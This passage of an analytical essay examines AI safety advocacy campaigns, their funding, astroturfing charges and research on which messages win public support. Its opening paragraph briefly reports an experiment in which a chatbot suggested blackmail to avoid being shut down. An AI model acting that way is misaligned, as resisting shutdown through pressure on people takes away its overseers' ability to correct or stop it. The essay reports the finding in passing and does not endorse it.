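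The 60% rule applies to a video's subject, not to the opinion its maker expresses. But a creator who hopes for a contract from ControlAI has a reason not to conclude that the danger is small, even if no one tells her what to say. Creators can also gain views by exaggerating. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety channel Species, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views.

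### Advertising in five states

The Future of Life Institute launched a more conventional campaign, "Protect What's Human", in February 2026. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, wrote that it "could spend up to $8 million", starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine (2026), a local news site, reported that the institute was spending $1.2 million on television, streaming and online advertisements in North Carolina. At $10–30 per thousand showings, that buys 40–120 million showings, or roughly four to eleven per resident.

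The advertisements praise the hands that built America and point out that a machine can't teach a son right from wrong. The lines Hardin quotes don't mention superintelligence or extinction. The institute launched the campaign under its own name and openly campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. But someone who likes an advertisement has agreed only that human work matters, so the institute can't count her as a supporter of the ban.

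### What 300 million subscribers means

The Team Human campaign, which began on 3 October 2026 with support from the Center for AI Safety, is much more direct. Its statement calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Team Human claims in *Keep Humans in Control of AI* that creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total have signed. That total is believable, since the 21 biggest channels on its list have 276 million subscribers combined. But it is higher than the number of people, because someone who follows five of the channels is counted five times. Many subscribers no longer watch, and some are children.

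Creators can also sign without telling their audiences about the campaign. Mark Rober, who makes science videos, accounts for 83.1 million of the subscribers in the total, and all of them count even if he never mentions the campaign. The Center for AI Safety named three creators who had published videos: Kyle Hill, Lindsay Nikole and Species. Hill has 2.83 million subscribers, Species had just over 300,000 earlier in the year, and Nikole must have fewer than 2.5 million because her channel isn't among the 21 biggest. Together they have at most about 2% of the advertised total, though other creators may have posted too.

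Signatures from the public will be a better measure of support. The Center has promised to deliver them to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels, and Team Human asks for postcodes so it can send each signature to the signer's representative. Lawmakers may still wonder what the signers want. One creator signed because of the Hugging Face hack, Nikole signed "to protect the environment", and another wanted to fight misinformation.

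### Paid organisers and a national walkout

Irreplaceable, which launched on 28 August 2026, wants AI development paused and put under public control. Veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org run it. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that the group offered organisers $2,000 a week to look after about a dozen campuses each, and planned walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October. Covering 100 colleges would take eight or nine organisers, paid about $17,000 a week in total.

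Irreplaceable's ties to the Center for AI Safety go beyond a common donor. Protos, citing The Atlantic, reports that Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist at Irreplaceable, also works at the Center. When Ornstein joined the second group of Frame fellows, Frame told effective altruists in its announcement that Irreplaceable had originated at the Center.

The walkout took place on 20 October. Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze*, which relied on Irreplaceable's own information, reported that students from more than 50 campuses were expected to take part, about half the original target. UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development* cites a similar figure from France 24, but for cities. Nobody seems to have published a national head count. A few dozen students marched at San Diego State University that day, according to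 KPBS's *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (2026), which doesn't connect their march with Irreplaceable.

Irreplaceable asked for a freeze until the public has a say, a share in AI's economic benefits, and protection from catastrophic risks. Local groups had different emphases. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reports that students there, who organised with a group called Dream Defenders, talked mainly about surveillance. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reports that Colorado students demanded a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres, and that one organiser complained about classmates who cheat. The San Diego students wanted their university system to cancel a $39 million contract with OpenAI.

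In Boston, a local group sponsored the event with Irreplaceable, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026), published beforehand. The president of the state's teachers' union called there for "educators, not ed-tech", Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reported.

This variety makes it harder to argue that the students were reading from a script. It is also a problem for the Center for AI Safety, because cancelling a university's chatbot contract would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

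### The charge of astroturfing

Critics say a few rich effective altruists are paying for the appearance of a popular revolt. Protos quotes a sceptic who said Irreplaceable was astroturfing. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

*Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a March 2026 article in the conservative newsletter The Dossier, accused Humans First of manufacturing support. It claims that two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group without publicizing where they worked, and that the Center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. If the first claim is right, Humans First should have told its supporters where the two worked. The article also calls the group a vehicle for censorship, but offers little evidence for this beyond distrust of the word "safety".

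A month later Humans First appointed the Republican activist Amy Kremer chair and announced that it would work only with conservatives, while its progressive staff left to form their own organisation. The Dossier took this as a confession, but it could equally be a practical decision that conservatives are better at persuading conservatives. The newsletter's first article concedes that Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck may hold their views on AI sincerely. It says the organisers had "harvested" those views instead of building them, but recruiting people who already agree with you is ordinary politics.

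### The employees' letter

The most detailed version of the charge concerns "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to exploit the Hugging Face hack.

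Wang writes that the signatories called on the government to slow automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reports a milder request, saying that they were not yet asking any company to slow down but wanted the US government to support an international effort to lay the technical and political groundwork.

Some of Wang's links are real but weak. Encode's *Donate* confirms that the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute fund Encode, but gives no amounts. It also lists the Heising-Simons and Archewell foundations, and says that Encode refuses money from corporations and from executives at frontier AI companies, though it accepts gifts from those companies' ordinary employees. Page Hedley of Guidelight was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but the fund closed in 2022, before Hedley was there.

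Wang's link between Anthropic and Steven Adler, also of Guidelight, fails too. Wang notes that Adler donated to a political committee, Jobs and Democracy, which gets most of its money from Public First Action, which gets most of its money from Anthropic. But Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* explains that Anthropic gave its $20 million on condition that nobody use it to influence federal elections. The money that Public First Action passed to its committees, at least $5.5 million, came from other donors, whose names it keeps secret. That secrecy is a fair complaint against a group that campaigns for transparency.

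A shared funder shows only that two groups appealed to the same donor. To show that the donor directed them, a critic would need evidence that the donor wrote the letter, approved the text or made a grant depend on the result, and none of these links provides it. Ornstein's two jobs are a closer tie than any Wang found between the letter and those alleged to control it, because someone who works for both organisations can carry plans from one to the other.

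The signatories are the best evidence about the letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on the first day, shows 1,134 people, 867 of them named. Outsiders can't easily check the other 267. The named engineers at rival companies have well-paid jobs in the industry they want governments to be able to slow, and a grant to Encode doesn't explain why they signed.

A more plausible suspicion is that OpenAI and Anthropic gained more from the letter than effective altruists did. Zvi Mowshowitz, a strong supporter of the letter, reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies endorsed it, and managers can easily support a request that places no burden on their company today.

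### Who spends more

Safety campaigners reply that paying to spread a view doesn't make it false or its holders insincere. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* points out that Jacob Coxon's resignation message got over 100 million views on X in a day, and that the industry would buy that kind of attention if it could. Zvi Mowshowitz cites polling by David Shor in which 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. A few million dollars of advertising can't plausibly have created all that concern, though it may have directed some of it.

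Campaigners also say the industry spends more. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI, the sister organisation of Leading the Future, would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring of 2026. TechNet, a network of technology executives, has a $25 million publicity programme.

| Campaigner | Sum | What it covers |
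|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (industry) | $140 million | Money it claims to have raised for elections |
| TechNet (industry) | $25 million | Its "AI for America" publicity |
| Build American AI (industry) | At least $10 million | Advertising up to spring 2026 |
| Public First Action (safety) | At least $25.5 million | $20 million from Anthropic, the rest from secret donors |
| Future of Life Institute (safety) | Up to $8 million | Protect What's Human |

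On these figures the industry leads by about five to one, although the sums date from different months and some of the industry's money may be counted twice. The comparison leaves out Coefficient Giving, which expects to give over $1 billion in 2026, because little of that goes to advertising or elections. It also counts money from Anthropic, one of the biggest AI companies, as safety money.

The industry has manufactured support too, though this does not excuse a safety group that hides its donors. Newsio (2025) describes a memo for a $10 million campaign by the industry's political committee that promised 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in one week. Obsolete recounts a WIRED investigation which found that a marketing agency working for Build American AI had offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat to Americans. One of Build American AI's contractors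 also used AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future said it had not known the contractor was using them and had ended the arrangement.

### A flood of new money

In *The Flood*, published in July 2026, Anton Leicht warned that the charge of manufactured support would become easier to make. He expected employees of AI companies to become very rich when their employers went public, and some of them to spend the money on AI policy. He thought this could rescue a chaotic debate. But Washington had only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, and he feared that if the money flowed "too narrowly and visibly" it would provoke opponents and perhaps put politicians off the whole subject.

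Leicht's example is a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, which would have turned the strictest state rules for frontier AI into federal law and overridden many other state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First Action, ran advertisements against Trahan. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children, and the campaign didn't discuss what the bill would do for safety. Leicht liked the bill, so he is not a neutral judge of the campaign.

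He wants new donors to fund a wider range of groups, including ones that disagree with the current leaders. That would also weaken the astroturfing charge, since it is hard to accuse organisations that disagree with each other of coordinating their message. Anthropic's share sale in November has brought the expected surge in donations closer.

### Telling real support from rented support

Almost every large campaign has paid staff, so paying people doesn't by itself make a campaign fake. A campaign has a good claim to genuine support if it discloses who funds it, its members can change its demands, and they carry on after its funding runs out.

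Irreplaceable does badly on disclosure. According to Protos, its privacy page names an Education Fund and an Action Fund but no donors, and a student who joins a walkout can't easily find out who paid the organiser. It does better on control, since local groups brought their own demands and nobody seems to have stopped them, but it is unknown whether they could have dropped the call for a freeze. The walkout came less than two months after the launch, so we can't tell from it whether the campuses would organise another without an organiser paid $2,000 a week.

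"Pacing the Frontier" discloses more. Its organisers named the two non-profits that helped them, and Wang found Encode's funders on a list that Encode publishes. Signatories had little control over the demands, because they could only accept or refuse a finished text, although 70 of the first 1,134 added public comments. More than 1,300 people had signed by the time Team Human cited the letter. Their careers don't depend on a grant to Encode or Guidelight, but signing is a single act, and few of them have yet risked their jobs as Coxon did. The letter therefore shows real support for a modest request, but much less support for a movement.

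Some protests start without an outside organiser. In November, nearly 200 students walked out of an arts school in New Haven, Connecticut, after the school celebrated a student named Gabriel with an AI-generated poster. WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026) reports that Gabriel contacted another student, Ash Emka, and they planned a petition and then the walkout. More people took part than in San Diego's march, and the principal could meet their demand without action by Congress. Emka wants the school to let its own art students make the posters.

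## What is known about which messages and tactics win support

Most of the advice campaigners give each other about messages is based on polls, which record what people already think, and some is based on message tests, in which people say which argument they find most convincing. To find out whether a message changes people's minds, researchers have to run experiments that randomly assign people different messages, and they have run few of these on AI.

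### Which dangers move people

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to care more about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Its announcement, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), reports that 60% worried about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. It also reports that women were 2.2 times more concerned than men, but doesn't explain how the ratio was calculated. A Swedish follow-up by Futurion (2026) also found women more pessimistic, and found fear of unemployment more widespread than in the first five countries.

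Existential risk came last in a separate American message test, as Transformer says it did in this survey. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 people 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Jobs came first, children second and weapons of mass destruction third, ahead of inequality and mental health. Among people aged 18–24, though, existential risk came fourth.

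This kind of test ranks messages well, but a message that comes last can still persuade people. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy line can also make a whole theme rank low. Mental health did badly largely because of the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The winning theme may be weaker than it looks, because people in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely thought of politics as the remedy. They felt it was up to them to retrain.

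Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a randomised trial in March 2026 that came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder new to AI safety, reports the results. The trial had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the scores are relative to the best message, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post doesn't break this figure down by harm.

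The post is less reliable on trends. It says Seismic found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work at Seismic, say that various polls show it steady at around 60%.

Companies can counter the environmental message with good news about AI's environmental effects. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested positive and negative messages about these effects on a sample of 2,142 Americans. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies.

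Extinction ranked lowest in two tests that used different methods in different countries. This is decent evidence that it was a poor opening message for the general public, at least before the summer of 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and they pay less attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They concede that nobody has tested these explanations on AI. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which moved the public on nuclear war. They respond that people then remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

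If they are right, the Hugging Face hack of July 2026 should have made the extinction message easier to believe, because it gave people something real to picture. The best evidence so far comes from focus groups that the consultants Engagious held with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August, after the hack. Participants turned a dial to rate each message as they heard it. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one story worked with all four groups. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the hack, and only then reached future catastrophes. But a focus group can't show whether the order made the difference, or whether anyone would act on the story a week later.

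Average responses to a message are also a poor guide to how a small movement's best recruits will respond. PauseAI needs a few thousand people who will give up their weekends, and a message that fails to persuade most listeners could still attract them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who filled in surveys before and after an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the risk after the event was 70%. People who choose to attend such an event are very different from the general public, but they are the sort of people PauseAI wants. Politicians may also respond differently from the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that ControlAI, with a team of three, used the extinction argument to persuade over a hundred British parliamentarians from several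 parties to publicly back AI safety measures.

Appeals to future generations, the longtermists' own argument, have had little testing on AI. The nearest good experiment is about climate change. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,654 American parents were given either a factual report, a letter from an unnamed person in the future, or a letter that seemed to come from their own child in the future. Both letters made parents feel more for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations to an environmental charity. AI campaigners might do better, since they can also appeal to parents' fear for children alive now, but the result is a reason not to assume that a moving message will win support.

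No published trial seems to have compared a message about art or copyright with one about extinction. The Seismic test did not include art or copyright as a theme. Campaigners who court artists are therefore guessing how the rest of the public will respond to artists' complaints.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

The charge that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms has been better tested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style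 of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups only in subject.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

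In one contrary result from the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of the severity of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, about three will look significant by chance at the 5% level. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed significance. When they repeated the measurement on 4,800 new people, they found no drop.

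In the experiments, reading a few frightening headlines didn't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. These studies can't show what years of such headlines would do, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

### Why popular rules change few votes

Large majorities say they want AI regulated. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely American voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In most questions, respondents chose between a policy and the strongest objection to it. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven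 countries, also found broad support for regulation, which did not depend on whether people were on the left or the right.

In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

Campaigners for a ban have reason to be cautious about these polls, because people may well agree with a ban when the alternative is a reckless race and still prefer something milder when a pollster offers it. Given three options, voters in the AI Policy Institute poll preferred required safeguards to either no regulation or a ban. The Future of Life Institute poll found a majority for a ban on superintelligence, but its respondents were choosing between opposing statements.

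The larger problem is salience, or how much the issue affects people's votes. A poll showing 70% support for strict rules on AI doesn't measure how many of those supporters would change their vote over it. Suppose 7,000 of a district's 10,000 voters want strict rules. If only 2% of those 7,000 would change their vote over the issue, a politician who sides with the industry loses 140 votes, and may win back more with advertisements the industry pays for. If 20% would change their vote, she loses 1,400 votes and probably her seat.

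AI still looks more like the first case. In Seismic's 2025 survey, people ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. David Shor's polling still ranked it only in the middle of the list of issues in the autumn of 2026. People don't treat extinction as urgent either, although they take it seriously. In five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, *Beliefs about the end of humanity* found that participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be higher for prevention to become the top priority.

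*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that what average citizens wanted had almost no independent effect on what the government did, while organised interests had a large effect. The post argues that this describes issues voters don't care much about, and that money matters less once they do care. Data centres fit that argument. A Gallup poll in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed having one nearby, and in November local voters acted on that opposition almost everywhere they had the chance. *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 British adults, claims that views on AI are increasingly shaping how people vote there too. That claim is harder to support with a survey, since people aren't very good at explaining their own votes.

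### Who should deliver the message

AI safety groups have spent heavily on creators and celebrities, assuming that audiences trust them more than they trust researchers. No published experiment seems to have tested this for AI by giving people the same warning from an actor, an illustrator, a YouTuber and a scientist. View counts for sponsored videos measure reach but not whether viewers changed their minds.

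Trippenbach and colleagues cite research from the 1940s onwards which found that voters were influenced mainly by people they knew and respected in their own communities. This supports recruiting teachers, priests and shop stewards more clearly than it supports recruiting film stars. People who have followed a YouTuber for ten years may feel that they know him, and a trial should test whether he influences them as a neighbour would.

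The climate experiment is slightly relevant because it also varied the messenger. A letter from the parents' own future child did no better than one from a stranger, so a messenger whom the audience should care about more doesn't automatically persuade them more. But both letter-writers were imaginary and an AI system wrote their letters, so the result is only weak evidence about how persuasive Mark Hamill is.

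A proper test would have to separate the messenger's effect from differences in the audience, because Hank Green's viewers chose to watch him and may feel differently about science than other people do. Researchers would need to show his video, and one of a scientist reading the same script, to random samples of his followers and of people who have never heard of him. They would also have to survey the participants again some weeks later, because a familiar presenter may hold people's attention without having much lasting effect.

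### How radicals can help or hurt moderates

In a 2025 report on AI movements, which Transformer quotes, Social Change Lab called most AI advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". It thought social movements could be well suited to a technology that changes quickly and unpredictably. AI protests had hardly begun, so this was a judgement about what might work, drawn partly from other causes.

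In 2021, members of Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked the tactic, and the group declared that it had failed. But Social Change Lab, which studied the protests, credits them with greatly raising the profile of home insulation. More moderate groups already working on the subject then got a better hearing and won changes in policy.

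Researchers call this a radical flank effect. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report on AI movements, told Transformer that it can help or harm a movement. A radical group can draw attention to a subject, which benefits everyone working on it, and may also make moderates look reasonable by comparison. But it can make the whole movement feel "tarnished", particularly if somebody turns violent.

Insulate Britain is a single case, and energy prices were rising steeply at about the same time, which would have made people think about insulation anyway. The group was also asking for warmer houses, which hardly anyone objects to, so drivers could dislike the protesters and still like the policy. A pause in AI development faces opposition from a powerful industry and would mean giving up something people may want, so an unpopular protest might do it more harm.

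Whether radical tactics help or harm moderate groups probably depends on whether the public can tell the groups apart. After someone blocks a road, a moderate group can say that it shares the goal but rejects the method, and offer politicians a bill. This is harder after an attack like the one on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, because some people may have first heard of AI safety as the suspect's motive. PauseAI kept recruiting afterwards, but nobody knows how many people the attack put off.

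Rogers also thinks the climate movement could be so varied because its members agreed on one goal, slowing and reversing global warming. She wondered whether people worried about AI could ever agree on a single goal. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, doubts it. He expects passionate people with a poor understanding of the situation to overwhelm any broad alliance, and cites the dispute over how much water data centres use as an example of the two sides failing to agree even on facts.

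### Whether one worry leads to another

Advocates of a broad coalition assume that someone who joins to protect her job or copyright will come to support limits on superintelligence, or at least won't trade them away. Surveys give this some support. In *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, people who agreed with one statement about the risks of AI tended to agree with the others, whether about ethics or catastrophe. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues on similar grounds that different fears about AI usually strengthen each other.

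But a correlation doesn't show that one fear causes another. A person who distrusts technology companies will probably agree with every criticism of them, with or without a campaign. Hoes and Gilardi may already have better evidence, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms and they asked all participants about existential risks. The regressions in their article cover only the effect of the extinction headlines, but they have published their data, so another researcher could check whether reading about bias and job losses made people more worried about catastrophe.

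Trippenbach and colleagues take a different approach, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. They hope that anger over suicides linked to chatbots will produce laws on safety testing, independent audits, liability and whistleblowers, which regulators could later use against catastrophic risks. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a British precedent. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died, her father campaigned against the harmful material Instagram had shown her. The Online Safety Act that eventually followed went far beyond her case, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. The author chose a successful campaign, though, and even this one led to a law that regulates what children see but doesn't limit how powerful a system a company may build. Copyright seems a less promising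 start, because staff at a licensing office have no reason to learn how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

Finding out whether recruits come round would not be difficult. Researchers could take a sample that included plenty of creative workers and assign people at random to four groups:

| Group | Reads about |
|---|---|
| 1 | Something unrelated to AI |
| 2 | Lost jobs and unlicensed training |
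| 3 | Loss of control and extinction |
| 4 | Lost jobs and unlicensed training, then the Hugging Face hack, then extinction |

A month later, they would ask everyone to sign a real petition for limits on superintelligence. If group 2 signed more often than group 1, worries about jobs would be leading people to support those limits even when campaigners hadn't connected the two issues. If only group 4 signed more often than group 1, campaigners would have to make the connection. Comparing groups 3 and 4 would show whether starting with jobs helps at all.

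If about 25% of people sign, the researchers would need roughly 1,250 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 30%. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal from Social Change Lab, budgets $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants, or about $8 each. At that price, recruiting 5,000 people, enough for four groups of 1,250, would cost about $41,000, plus salaries and the follow-up. That is a small fraction of the Future of Life Institute's advertising budget. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial registered in June 2026, has a similar structure. It randomly assigns people to different videos, then measures what they expect for jobs and whether they support rules on AI.

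The researchers could end with the most useful question, which is whether each participant would accept a hypothetical deal in which AI companies pay artists for their work and retrain people who lose their jobs, and governments in return set no limits on superintelligence. An alliance can survive its members' different reasons for joining, but not if most of them would accept that deal. PauseAI and Ekō could email the same question to their own supporters now, at little cost, and group the answers by why people first signed up.
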